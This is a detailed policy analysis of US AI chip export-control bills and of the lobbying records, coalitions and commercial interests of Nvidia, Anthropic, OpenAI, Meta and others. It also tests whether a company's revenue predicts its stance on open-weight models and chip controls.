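Lawmakers in both parties who see China as a military rival lead the campaign. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, has accused Chinese companies of buying what chips they can and "stealing what they cannot". His committee concluded that DeepSeek developed its model with restricted Nvidia chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Bill Foster, a Democrat, proposed compulsory location checks in 2025, before Republicans had signed on to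 any specific bill, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*.

The members share some concerns but not all. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, sponsored both the GAIN AI and AI OVERWATCH acts. Warren argued for GAIN partly on behalf of small businesses, which she said should not have to "wait in line behind China's tech giants", as quoted in Mondaq's *"America First" For AI Chips*. Banks is one of the Senate's most prominent China hawks. House leaders of both parties backed several of the chip bills after the scandal over Jensen Huang, according to Hindustan Times' *US lawmakers push tougher AI chip export curbs on China*.

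The administration is divided. It lobbied with Nvidia against GAIN in 2025 and has not endorsed the 2026 bills, although the White House contributed language on overseas data centres to the AI OVERWATCH Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says his department had wanted for months to add Megaspeed to the government's list of restricted companies, but the Financial Times reported that Commerce delayed the listing.

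Security think tanks supply much of the evidence and some of the officials. Emily Kilcrease of CNAS is a former US trade official. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations supports the MATCH Act and technical measures against diversion, and argues that tighter tool controls would preserve the American and allied lead in chipmaking. The Foundation for American Innovation's reason for supporting tracking sounds closer to Nvidia's. Its paper *The Chip Security Act* argues that Washington can allow more exports if it knows the chips are staying with their buyers.

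AI safety groups have their own interest in limiting China's computing power, but in public they often make the same arguments as security hawks. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a group that warns about catastrophic risks from AI, endorsed the Chip Security Act, citing Chinese missile simulations and surveillance of Uyghurs. Its endorsement includes the CNAS estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips but omits the range, which Epoch reports as 20,000 to 800,000. Avellar and Grunewald give a reason more specific to AI safety. They hope tools developed to enforce export rules could one day verify an international agreement on advanced AI.

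Anthropic belongs to the coalition mainly because Amodei fears authoritarian military power, but in his July statement he proposes no specific method of stopping smugglers, such as location checks. Anthropic also argues that chip limits would indirectly reduce misuse by making it harder to train dangerous models in countries where American testing rules don't apply.

Microsoft and Amazon joined the coalition on one bill by supporting the GAIN AI Act, which would have protected their access to chips against Chinese rivals, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia scores lobbying win as US Congress rejects chip export bill*. Another attraction, described in Mondaq's summary of the Senate version, was that exporters would have had to certify that foreign buyers wouldn't use the chips to compete with Americans outside the buyers' home market. A Chinese cloud company could therefore have used the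 chips to serve customers in China, but not to compete with Amazon for customers in Indonesia.

Their support for GAIN is weak evidence of their view on tracking. One version of the Chip Security Act would have made compliance fairly easy for them. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would have let an American company with secure, continuous control of its chips certify that every chip was accounted for, instead of having the chips respond to a server.

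### Do toolmakers and tracking companies want the mandates?

American toolmakers have a commercial reason to want the MATCH Act. According to ChinaTalk, US rules stop Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA from servicing machines at advanced Chinese plants, while ASML and Tokyo Electron are still allowed to. Equal rules would end their foreign competitors' advantage.

But it is unclear whether the three companies favour the bill, and they also have reasons to dislike it. It would write limits on their sales into law, where a friendlier administration couldn't lift them. It would also cover whole companies, including Huawei and the memory maker CXMT, instead of individual plants. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) explains that this would stop those companies from buying machines for older plants and moving them to advanced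 ones. American toolmakers could lose sales to the older plants as well. The sponsors say they are concerned with China's military and the American lead in AI, not fairness to American toolmakers.

Sellers of tracking technology, by contrast, have openly lobbied for a mandate. In June 2026 six companies that specialise in tracking sensitive shipments wrote to congressional leaders in support of the Chip Security Act. NBC News says the companies would probably benefit from the act. They included GeoComply, which checks the location of customers for streaming and betting companies, and Multibeam and Fortaegis. They argued that verification would bring chipmakers faster export approvals and larger sales. Earlier that year, GeoComply and the American Security Fund, an advocacy group, had made the case for the act in *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*.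 The letter doesn't show whether Lucid Computing, a start-up that sells location checks for AI chips, has also lobbied for a mandate.

### Where the members disagree

The GAIN AI Act would have given American buyers priority, while the AI OVERWATCH Act would forbid sales of the best chips to China. Priority gives a cloud company that wants more chips most of what it needs, but it doesn't satisfy China hawks, because chips left over after American demand is met can go to Chinese buyers. GAIN would have required exporters to certify that they had no backlog of American orders and didn't expect the sale to create one. That would have worked much like a ban while American companies were still waiting for chips. In 2025, hawks were also drafting the SAFE Act, which would have written the existing limits into law.

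Supporters of tracking also disagree about how much it should accomplish. The Foundation for American Innovation and the tracking companies want checks so that American firms can sell more chips abroad. Warren wants location checks alongside a ban on sales to China. Both sides can support the Chip Security Act but would disagree about what Commerce should do with the information, for example when Malaysia asks for a large shipment and checks there have found nothing wrong.

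Remote disabling is more divisive. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that it opposes kill switches and that the Chip Security Act "explicitly forbids" them. But the clause it quotes says only that the act may not be read as requiring a kill switch or geofencing, which would make a chip stop working outside an approved area. A manufacturer could still add either one voluntarily. The worry that tracking could lead to disabling has some basis, because some researchers behind the tracking proposals have raised the possibility themselves. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published in 2024, suggested that regulators might one day lock chips remotely if they turned up in restricted places.

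Under the MATCH Act, Commerce would first negotiate with allies, then bind their companies if the talks failed. Those companies have a lot at stake. ASML, for example, expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. The act's sponsors think Washington has waited long enough, after years of adopting stricter controls first and letting allies catch up.

Advocates who want to use chip verification for a future AI agreement have more reason to worry about this kind of pressure. An agreement like the one Avellar and Grunewald describe would need other governments, perhaps including China's, to accept the checks. If those governments come to see location checks as a way for Washington to enforce its own export rules, they may be less willing to accept them as neutral monitoring.

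## What lobbying records show and what they leave out

Most public figures for these coalitions' spending are self-reported by companies and trade groups. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires lobbying firms, and organisations with lobbyists on staff, to register and report every three months unless they spend very little. Congress publishes the reports, and journalists and watchdog groups add them up. The reports are good evidence that a company lobbied on a bill and of roughly how much it spent overall, but poor evidence of what it wanted.

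### What a company must report

The standard form, *Lobbying Report*, requires outside firms to state their income from a client and employers of in-house lobbyists to state their expenses. Filers choose general subjects from a fixed list, describe the bills and topics under each, and name their lobbyists and the parts of government those lobbyists contacted. Reports are due 20 days after the quarter ends, so those covering the Huang scandal and the final bargaining over the defense bill won't appear until January 2027. Anyone who knowingly violates the rules can be fined up to $200,000.

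Nvidia (2026) reported $1.29 million in lobbying spending for January to March 2026, across five subjects: trade, energy, labour and competition, computers, and defence. Under trade it named the Chip Security, AI OVERWATCH and Remote Access Security acts and the coming defence bill, but it named no specific bill under the other four subjects. Its lobbyists contacted both chambers of Congress, Commerce, Treasury and three White House offices about trade.

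The company listed the same five lobbyists under every subject, along with their past government jobs. One of them, Zachary Isakowitz, had been legislative director to Representative Michael McCaul, a senior member of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) had listed him as one of its three lobbyists a year earlier. These details show who has connections but not whether those connections changed anyone's vote.

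### Totals for 2025 and 2026

No single published tally covers all the main companies, so the table combines several. For example, Meta's 2025 figure adds $13.8 million for January to June, counted by Issue One, a group that campaigns on money in politics, to $5.8 million for July to September, reported in Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). Meta's latest quarterly figure comes from Gold (2026), *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, and typical quarterly figures for Microsoft and Google come from UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*.

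The newest figures for Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The 2026 totals for Anthropic and OpenAI include first-quarter estimates calculated from the growth rates in The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*. The full-year figures for Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association come from the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group.

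| Organisation | 2025 | 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $19.6 million, January–September | $5.9 million, July–September | Issue One, Axios, Gold |
| Google | $11.4 million, January–September | Usually over $3 million a quarter | Issue One, Axios, UA.News |
| Microsoft | $7.2 million, January–September | At least $2 million a quarter | Issue One, Axios, UA.News |
| Amazon | $4.4 million, July–September | – | Axios |
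| Nvidia | $4.97 million | $4.7 million, January–September | Revolving Door Project, company filings |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | About $5.6 million, January–September | Company filings, The Next Web, Infobae |
| OpenAI | Under $4 million | About $3.7 million, January–September | UA.News, The Next Web, Infobae |
| Semiconductor Industry Association | $1.82 million | $450,000, January–March | Revolving Door Project |
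| AMD | $80,000 a quarter to one outside firm | – | Legis1 |
| Andreessen Horowitz | – | – | – |

A dash marks a figure missing from these tallies. The AMD figure, from the lobbying-data company Legis1, covers only lobbying by the firm Cornerstone and is probably well below AMD's total.

Meta's total is by far the largest, but Axios notes that the biggest technology companies also lobby on content moderation, digital taxes, privacy and online safety. Nvidia lobbies on a narrower set of issues, and its spending grew much faster, from $640,000 in 2024 to nearly eight times as much in 2025. Anthropic spent $2.11 million from July to September 2026, almost as much as Nvidia's $2.15 million.

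At least one of the biggest AI spenders, Anthropic, is paying to argue for rules. It wants chip controls and mandatory testing, though critics dispute how strong those rules would be. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* quotes a conflicting claim from Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". He was also counting campaign donations.

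Lobbyist counts show a similar pattern. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI had 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, including 174 for Alphabet and Meta (Fortune, 2026). Issue One counted 324 in the second quarter. Thirty of those worked for outside firms that represented at least two of the six companies, so some firms may have clients who disagree about chips. The counts also include lobbyists who spend only a few hours a month on a client.

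### Why published totals disagree

The Project On Government Oversight reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026. The companies' own reports add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting methods. Nvidia uses the tax code's definition of lobbying, while the other two use the lobbying act's. The tax code's definition leaves out contacts with most agency officials below cabinet rank, so Nvidia's figure isn't strictly comparable with Anthropic's. But the choice of definition can't explain the gap if both totals come from the same three reports.

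A likelier explanation is that POGO added outside firms' reported fees to each employer's own total, which is supposed to include them already. Legis1 warns that an organisation with both in-house and outside lobbyists "can be counted more than one way". Infobae's figures for Nvidia, $6 million for 2025 and $6.04 million for the first nine months of 2026, follow the same pattern, as each is more than $1 million above the company's own reports. If POGO did count the fees twice, its estimate of $37 million for the three companies since the start of 2024 is too high. Its finding that their spending rose 61 per cent in a year is less affected, because both years would include the error.

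Industry totals vary even more. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech's $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026) puts the technology industry's surge at $109 million, while Issue One (2026) counts $41.8 million for 11 companies and their trade associations in the first half of 2026. A line under Issue One's headline says the $41.8 million was for April to June alone, but the group's first-quarter count of $20 million, in *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026), shows that the sum covers the full half-year.

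### Reconstructing the $10.5 million headline

CBS News reported in December 2026 that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, had helped run a "nearly $10.5 million" lobbying effort to preserve the industry's ability to sell technology to China. According to the article, Nvidia spent nearly $5 million in 2025, up from $90,000 in 2022, and the Semiconductor Industry Association spent $1.8 million in 2025, including $250,000 for outside firms. The two 2025 sums total about $6.8 million, which is about $3.7 million less than the figure reported for the whole effort.

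Adding 2026 spending might close the gap. Nvidia and the association together reported $1.74 million for January to March, which brings the total to about $8.5 million. Nvidia's second quarter adds $1.25 million, and if the association spent $450,000 again, the total would be $10.2 million. Adding Nvidia's third quarter would raise it well above the headline figure.

Excluding the association, Nvidia has spent about $10.3 million on lobbying since the start of 2024. Two sums covering different years and filers therefore come within about $300,000 of CBS's figure, but neither matches it. CBS doesn't identify the years or filers behind its total, so readers can't reconstruct it from the published figures.

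The description of what the money was for is harder to defend than the arithmetic. In early 2025 the association reported $500,000 for nine subjects, including export controls, chemical regulation, visas for skilled workers, research funding and tax credits. Nvidia's reports also covered energy and quantum computing. Lobbying over sales to China could have taken most of the money but did not take all of it, and nobody outside the two organisations can tell how much it took.

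CBS also reports that Nvidia went from four lobbyists "on its payroll" in 2022 to 34 in 2025. Nvidia's own report for early 2026 lists five, so unless the company dismissed most of its lobbyists within months, the 34 must include people at outside firms.

### What the reports leave out

Filers don't have to divide their spending by bill or even by subject. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce leads Legis1's ranking of all lobbying organisations with $71.2 million, but that total doesn't show how much, if any, was spent on chip exports. Descriptions of the work can also be vague. The firm Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck described its work for Nvidia as "related to international trade in the semiconductor industry", according to Bloomberg Government.

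Filers also don't have to state which side they took. Nvidia and Anthropic both listed the AI OVERWATCH Act in their 2026 reports, although they are on opposite sides of the dispute over chip controls. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that listing a subject doesn't show support or opposition, and that spending doesn't show that a company got what it wanted.

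Executives can lobby without appearing in the reports. The act treats an employee as a lobbyist only if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least a fifth of their working time for that employer on lobbying over three months. That is 104 hours in a 13-week quarter of 40-hour weeks. Huang could meet the president several times a quarter and stay far below the threshold. CBS's sources said Teter at times called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, several times a day. Four ten-minute calls every working day would take about 43 hours a quarter, so he could also stay below the threshold unless preparing for the calls took much longer than making them. Neither Huang nor Teter is among Nvidia's five listed lobbyists.

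The act also exempts some conversations that are important in export disputes. Companies need not report contacts with an agency about its law-enforcement investigations or about filings it must keep confidential, which probably covers many discussions of individual export licences. According to Lau and colleagues, The New York Times reported that Commerce agents investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. Even if the Times' account is complete, Nvidia might not have had to report that contact as lobbying.

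Lobbying through trade associations obscures which member pushed for what. Nvidia belongs to the Semiconductor Industry Association, the Information Technology Industry Council and TechNet, which together spent $6.67 million on lobbying in 2025, more than Nvidia itself spent. The act requires an association to name any member that helps fund and direct its lobbying, but generally not if its website already lists that member. The Semiconductor Industry Association's report for early 2025 names none. Shareholders organised by ICCR, an investor coalition, complained in a resolution that Nvidia doesn't disclose how much of its payments to trade associations goes to lobbying. Nvidia's *Public Policy Engagement* (2025) states that membership doesn't mean it agrees with every position an association takes. That is reasonable, but it makes tracing a position to one company even harder.

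Federal reports are least useful on open weights, because much of the lobbying took place in the states. ICCR cites an analysis of one company's disclosures, which found that 25 of 48 states did not disclose the amounts spent. The Revolving Door Project quotes TechNet's claim that it worked on 808 state bills and other measures in 2025 and achieved the outcome it wanted 87 per cent of the time. TechNet chose what to count as a success, so the percentage is mostly promotional, but the number of bills gives some idea of how much activity the federal figures miss.

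### Other records that help

Written arguments are the best evidence of what an organisation wants. When agencies ask for public comments on a proposed rule, they normally publish the replies. A signed comment shows its author's position and reasons, but the lobbying act doesn't count these comments as lobbying contacts. BIS can also issue export rules without asking for comments first, so companies may make their case privately before any public file exists. Open letters can also show an organisation's position. The association's quarterly reports only list bills, but Neuffer wrote to congressional leaders on its behalf that the GAIN AI Act was an "unprecedented expansion" of export controls that had bypassed normal committee review.

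Leaked drafts, such as the one of Anthropic's safety bill, can be more revealing because they weren't written for the public. They need corroboration, since a draft may be out of date or incomplete, but Anthropic's reply to its critics showed that this one was real.

The European Union's transparency register covers lobbying of its main institutions. Organisations estimate their own yearly spending, usually within a band too broad for close comparison, and list the EU laws they are trying to influence. The European Commission also publishes the dates and subjects of lobbyists' meetings with its commissioners and senior officials. An equivalent American rule would put Huang's talks with Lutnick on record.

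Election filings list who gave money to a campaign committee and where it went, but not what the donors hoped to gain. The association's own committee spends far less than super PACs do. ProPublica's *Semiconductor Industry Association Pac (Sia Pac)* shows spending of $9,500 in the 2026 election cycle up to 30 June, and CBS found that the committee's largest recipient, McCaul, had received $11,000 over ten years. Non-profits' yearly tax returns list their income, directors, highest-paid staff and grants to other organisations, and CBS used them to trace Teter's years on the association's board. The public versions generally omit donors' names and can appear almost a year after the period they cover.

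Licensing records show what the government decided. The records Representative Brian Mast released in November 2026 include approvals of 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, about a quarter of the total. The Pentagon now lists both as Chinese military companies. The figures can't show whether Nvidia's arguments, Trump's own views or something else led to the approvals. Mast sponsored the AI OVERWATCH Act, so he also had a reason to publish records that made the existing system look lax.

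### Unnamed sources

Reporters use unnamed sources to learn about phone calls and arguments that disclosure forms don't cover. Officials and former colleagues may speak only anonymously, and one former Commerce official told CBS that he feared retaliation. But readers can't judge whether an unnamed person saw an event, heard about it later or lost an argument with Teter. The former Commerce official, for example, was describing other people's beliefs when he said colleagues thought Nvidia's success had replaced national security as Commerce's priority. Reports can also share sources. The Korea Times notes that CNN and the Financial Times both described Teter's close ties to Commerce, but the two reports may not be independent confirmation.

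Some evidence about Teter's methods is on the record. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation wrote in August 2025 that Nvidia was "arming China's military". He told Hindustan Times that Nvidia then emailed his boss to complain that the organisation wasn't living up to its ideals and to offer a meeting between Teter and its top lawyer. Hammond has his own position on chip controls, but he is named, so readers can take that into account.

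Congress has the power to demand call logs and calendars that could be used to test the claims about Teter and Lutnick. When Lutnick appeared to back out of testifying on 10 December, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, threatened to subpoena him. The White House later said Lutnick would testify on another date.

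## Does a company's revenue predict its position?

In its simplest form, the self-interest charge is that how a company makes its money predicts its position on open weights and chip controls. Companies don't have to state in lobbying reports which side they took, so a test of this charge has to rely on what they did in public: the letters they signed, the bills they backed or fought, and the comments they sent to government agencies. For ten of the main companies, revenue predicts positions on chip controls fairly well and positions on open weights much less well.

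### A rule and its score

Testing whether revenue predicts position requires a rule that predicts a position for every company. A company that earns most of its money from something other than closed models, such as chips, cloud computing or advertising, should favour open-weight models, because free models either leave customers more to spend on its product or undercut rivals that charge for theirs. A company that earns most of its money from closed models should want limits on open ones.

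If revenue predicts a company's position on chip controls, companies that sell chips or chipmaking machines to China will oppose limits on those sales. Companies that buy chips will support limits on China, which leave more chips for American buyers and slow Chinese competitors, but they will oppose limits on friendly countries where they want to build data centres.

Positions on open weights come from the July 2026 letter. Microsoft's list of signatories includes all ten companies except Anthropic and ASML. Positions on chips come mostly from the fights over the diffusion rule, the GAIN AI Act and the 2026 bills. OpenAI's comes from its 2025 comment to the White House, in which it asked for stronger controls on China and lighter ones on democratic countries, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*. "Unclear" marks a company that hasn't taken a well-documented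 side.

| Company | Main revenue | Open weights: predicted | Open weights: taken | Chip controls: predicted | Chip controls: taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | AI chips | For | Signed (hit) | Against | Fought GAIN, sought changes to the 2026 bills (hit) |
| AMD | Processors | For | Signed (hit) | Against | Sought changes to the 2026 bills (hit) |
| Microsoft | Software and cloud | For | Signed (hit) | For on China, against on allies | Backed GAIN, opposed caps on friendly countries (hit) |
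| Amazon | Retail and cloud | For | Signed (hit) | For on China | Backed GAIN (hit) |
| Google | Advertising | For | Signed (hit) | For on China | Unclear |
| Meta | Advertising | For | Signed (hit) | For on China | Unclear |
| OpenAI | Closed models | Against | Signed (miss) | For on China | Asked for stronger controls (hit) |
| Anthropic | Closed models | Against | Did not sign (hit) | For on China | Asked for stronger controls (hit) |
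| Mistral | Models, many of them open | For | Signed (hit) | Against limits on Europe | Unclear |
| ASML | Chipmaking machines | Weakly for | Unclear | Against | Unclear |

Fifteen of the 20 predictions have enough evidence for a score. The rule gets 14 right and one wrong, OpenAI's signature.

ASML illustrates why five positions are left blank. It expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China, so the rule predicts that it opposes the MATCH Act. Negotiators softened the act's ban on servicing machines already in China, which Eastland calls a small win for toolmakers. But the change doesn't show who asked for it, and counting it as ASML's position would assume that revenue predicts position, which is the question being tested.

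### Why 14 out of 15 proves less than it seems

Eight of the nine companies with a score on open weights signed the letter. A forecaster who ignored revenue and guessed that all nine would sign would have been right about eight, as many as the rule. Signing required little of a company, and more than 270 organisations did it, so most of the open-weight scores are weak evidence on whether revenue predicts position.

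The chip column is better evidence. The rule correctly predicts all six companies' positions there, while guessing that every company would want controls on China gets only four right. But six companies is a small sample, and their positions are not independent. Nvidia and AMD belong to the same trade association and objected to the same bills, and the scores for Microsoft and Amazon depend largely on their support for one bill, GAIN.

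The score also depends on choices made after the results were known. The table classes Google as an advertising company, but Google also sells closed models, and classing it on that basis would make its signature a miss. The table scores Anthropic on the letter it refused to sign, but scoring it on the proposed ban on Chinese open models, which it opposed, would add another miss. Both changes are reasonable, and together they would reduce the total to 12 out of 15.

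The larger problem is that the rule would fit Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta whether or not they signed. If Microsoft had refused, a critic could have pointed to its stake in OpenAI. Amazon has invested in Anthropic, Google sells its closed Gemini models, and Meta's flagship had been closed since April. Only Nvidia, AMD, Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic had business models that clearly favored one side on open weights. The rule is right about four of these five if the test is Anthropic's refusal to sign, and about three if the test is the ban.

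NDTV's *The Great AI Rift*, an opinion piece by the policy adviser Subimal Bhattacharjee, shows how inferring a company's position from its revenue can mislead. He divides the industry into companies that rent out closed models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) and companies that want published weights, and reports that none of the first three signed the letter. That was true on the first day, but OpenAI and Google signed within days. His explanation of motives is sensible, and it fitted the facts on 24 July so well that he had little reason to check them again.

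### Three sellers of closed models

According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*, Anthropic was left alone in defending a business model that all three companies still depend on after OpenAI and Google signed. Revenue can't easily explain why companies with the same business chose differently. OpenAI is a better comparison for Anthropic than Google is, because Google's advertising could cover its losses if free models pushed prices down, while OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable business to cover theirs.

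OpenAI had taken its position well before the letter, telling the White House in March 2025 that choosing between open and closed models was "a false choice" and that the country needed both (quoted in Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, *The People Have Spoken*, 2025). Because OpenAI and Google also publish some weaker models, a broad restriction on open weights could cover their own products, and the letter called for no concessions from them.

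The rule that companies oppose regulation that would bind their own products fits OpenAI better. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that wants stricter AI rules, reports in *Lobbying on AI safety regulations* (2025) that OpenAI lobbied European officials in 2023 to exempt general-purpose models such as GPT-4 from strict obligations unless someone adapted them for specific uses. Meta pushed to keep open-source models out of the EU's high-risk category. OpenAI sold closed models and Meta gave its models away, but both asked for lighter rules on their own products.

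Anthropic fits that rule less well, because it has asked for mandatory tests that would cover its own models. But it also has a commercial reason to want the same tests for everyone. Bhattacharjee writes that the White House's framework for reviewing advanced models before release reportedly covers only the most powerful closed systems. If so, Anthropic already faces checks that developers of open models avoid, and its proposal to test both kinds would remove that disadvantage.

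Anthropic seems to have lost more goodwill than money by refusing to sign. Axios describes strained relations with developers, policymakers and partners as the company prepared to go public. But it reports that business customers kept paying premium prices, and that investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May, more than OpenAI.

### Why would Anthropic oppose a ban on its competitors?

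Amodei's opposition to a ban on Chinese open models is the best evidence against a simple revenue explanation of Anthropic's policy. In his July statement for Anthropic, he said that a ban "would protect US AI companies from competition". A company that cared only about next year's sales would probably have supported the ban, or at least said nothing.

People who think Anthropic was still following its interests can argue that the measures Amodei did support, limits on chips and on distillation, would hold back the same Chinese rivals at an earlier stage. They can also argue that open models may take fewer of Anthropic's customers than their prices suggest. Bhattacharjee cites estimates that the best open models trail the closed leaders by about four months and cost roughly a third as much for the same capability, but he says that large companies' use of them has reportedly fallen because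 these companies pay extra for support and top performance.

Anthropic also had reason to fear that banning another company's models on security grounds could set a precedent for banning its own. The government had forced two Anthropic models offline that summer after a dispute over how serious a security flaw was, according to Axios.

Each of these replies is plausible, and Anthropic may have had any of them in mind, but none came with a prediction made in advance. If Amodei had supported the ban, the same critics would have said that he wanted to remove competitors, so his decision not to support it is some evidence against them. That evidence is limited because he made the statement three days after the letter, when critics were accusing him of wanting a ban and much of the industry had come out against restrictions.

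Anthropic's 2025 comment to the White House is harder to interpret. According to Carvão and colleagues, it "strongly" recommended stronger controls on computing power and "appropriate export restrictions on certain model weights". They conclude that Anthropic saw openness as a national security risk. Such restrictions could stop some open releases, because a developer can't publish weights worldwide if the law forbids exporting them to some countries.

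But the quoted sentence could cover published weights, or only closed ones that a company might ship to a foreign data centre. Elsewhere in the comment, Anthropic warned that the theft of a single leading model could "collapse the export control regime", which is a worry about closed weights. The request can be reconciled with Amodei's claim that Anthropic never advocated a ban on open models as a category, though a developer of very capable open models would still have reason to worry about the request.

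Anthropic's position on chips has barely changed. It asked for tighter controls in March 2025. In July 2025 it praised parts of the administration's AI Action Plan but called strict export controls crucial, according to Axios' *What we're hearing on the AI action plan* (2025). It repeated the request a year later. Holding a position that annoys the government is some evidence of conviction, but tighter controls would both help Anthropic's revenue and address its stated fears, so these statements don't show which of the two explains its position.

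### Amazon's two stakes

Amazon profits from Anthropic as an investor and from open models as a seller of computing. The rule counts only revenue, so it leaves out the investment and predicts that Amazon would sign, which it did. A rule that counted everything a company owns would require weighing the two interests, and nobody outside Amazon has the figures to do that. Microsoft is in much the same position with OpenAI.

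A cloud company may not need to choose between open and closed models. It earns money when customers run either kind, so its safest policy is to avoid rules that would stop it from offering either. This would explain a late signature on a letter with modest demands, and why Amazon didn't campaign for Anthropic's side.

Carvão and colleagues write that Amazon saw openness as a vulnerability in 2025, but the sentence they quote as evidence is about how AI could help with cyber defence and doesn't mention open models. That isn't enough to show that Amazon changed its position between 2025 and 2026.

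### Nvidia and the two per cent

Nvidia campaigned for years to keep selling to China, but China now accounts for little of its revenue. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Eastland puts its sales of less advanced chips to China that quarter at $2.4 billion, or 2.1 per cent of the total.

The share is even smaller for the chips at the centre of the dispute. Nvidia said in August that its revenue from Chinese data centres was near zero, according to The Standard, and it has since stopped selling the H200 there. Its $130 billion forecast for the following quarter includes no data-centre computing revenue from China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

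Nvidia's current revenue therefore predicts its behaviour poorly, and the sales it hoped to win predict it better. Huang has valued the Chinese market at $50 billion, presumably a year. That would be $12.5 billion a quarter, or about 11 per cent of Nvidia's worldwide revenue in its latest quarter.

Lobbying is very cheap compared with such a market. Nvidia reported spending $4.97 million on it in 2025. At its latest gross margin of 74.8 per cent, $50 billion in sales would bring in about $37 billion after the cost of making the chips. Spending $4.97 million to win a year of such sales would break even if it raised the chance of success by about 0.013 percentage points. This estimate is rough, and the gain would be smaller if factories and memory suppliers couldn't keep up with demand, because each chip sold to China would displace one that Nvidia could have sold elsewhere. But even a tenth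 of the gain would justify the cost.

The same arithmetic makes the self-interest claim harder to refute. If lobbying pays at almost any odds of success, a company has a motive to lobby whether it earns 40 per cent of its revenue in China, 2 per cent or none. Revenue can show that Nvidia had a reason to fight, but it is less useful for explaining how hard Nvidia fought or when it stopped.

Who buys Nvidia's chips matters more for its position on open weights than its total revenue does. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue came from hyperscalers and $47.5 billion from smaller clouds, industrial companies and other businesses. Sales to hyperscalers grew 71 per cent in a year and sales to the other buyers grew 195 per cent, which implies that the other buyers'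 share of data-centre revenue rose from 31 to 44 per cent.

Hyperscalers can design their own chips, as Google does, and have strong bargaining power. Open models give thousands of smaller buyers something to run on their own hardware. In August 2026, when Nvidia released a small open model that runs on a single processor, Huang said that "free AI should be great for chips", according to Bhattacharjee. Closed models also run on Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia's interest in open ones is real but modest. It has a reason to support open weights but no strong reason to oppose closed models, which is roughly the position Huang took in July.

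### What moved first when companies changed course

A company that changes its position is a better test than one that doesn't, because if its revenue stayed the same, something else must have caused the change.

OpenAI released open-weight models in August 2025, although it still earned its money from closed ones. Bhattacharjee attributes the release to alarm at China's progress, and the timing is consistent with that. Chinese open models were already gaining users when OpenAI told the White House in March that it wanted both open and closed models. The administration's AI Action Plan, which encouraged open models, appeared only in July, too late to have prompted the training, though politics may have made the release more welcome. OpenAI's revenue gave it a reason to hold back its strongest systems, and it did. Altman also warned that year that nobody can recall released weights.

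Meta is the clearest case where revenue fails to predict a company's position. After giving Llama away, it released its new flagship, Muse Spark, as a closed model in April 2026. On 10 August it published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a smaller model with 30 billion parameters, and promised to publish Spark's as well. Meta earned its money from advertising throughout, so its source of revenue doesn't explain these changes.

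Competition is a more likely cause. Llama had lost much of its following to Chinese models by the summer of 2025, and Meta had less to gain from trying to lead a field in which it was falling behind. But competition alone doesn't explain the return to openness, because Meta still had those rivals in August. Politics was also changing. By July US officials were considering a ban on Chinese models, and Meta signed the letter on the 24th with its own flagship still closed. Glimmer came out 17 days later, along with a 6,500-word essay in which Zuckerberg called the concentration of AI in a few companies a danger and contrasted Meta with OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta had probably started on Glimmer before the letter, since a model of that size takes time to train and test, but the timing of the essay looks more political than the timing of the model.

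Nvidia supported open models before it announced its purchase of Hugging Face in September 2026. It had already released its own, gathered eight laboratories, including Mistral, into a coalition in March to build more, and promoted the July letter. The Next Web put the price of Hugging Face at $12.93 billion, about a fifth of Nvidia's net income for the quarter that ended in October. Once the deal closes, Nvidia will own the main site developers use to distribute open weights, so any restriction on publishing them would affect it directly. Hugging Face signed the letter as an independent company, but its future statements on the subject will be weaker as independent evidence.

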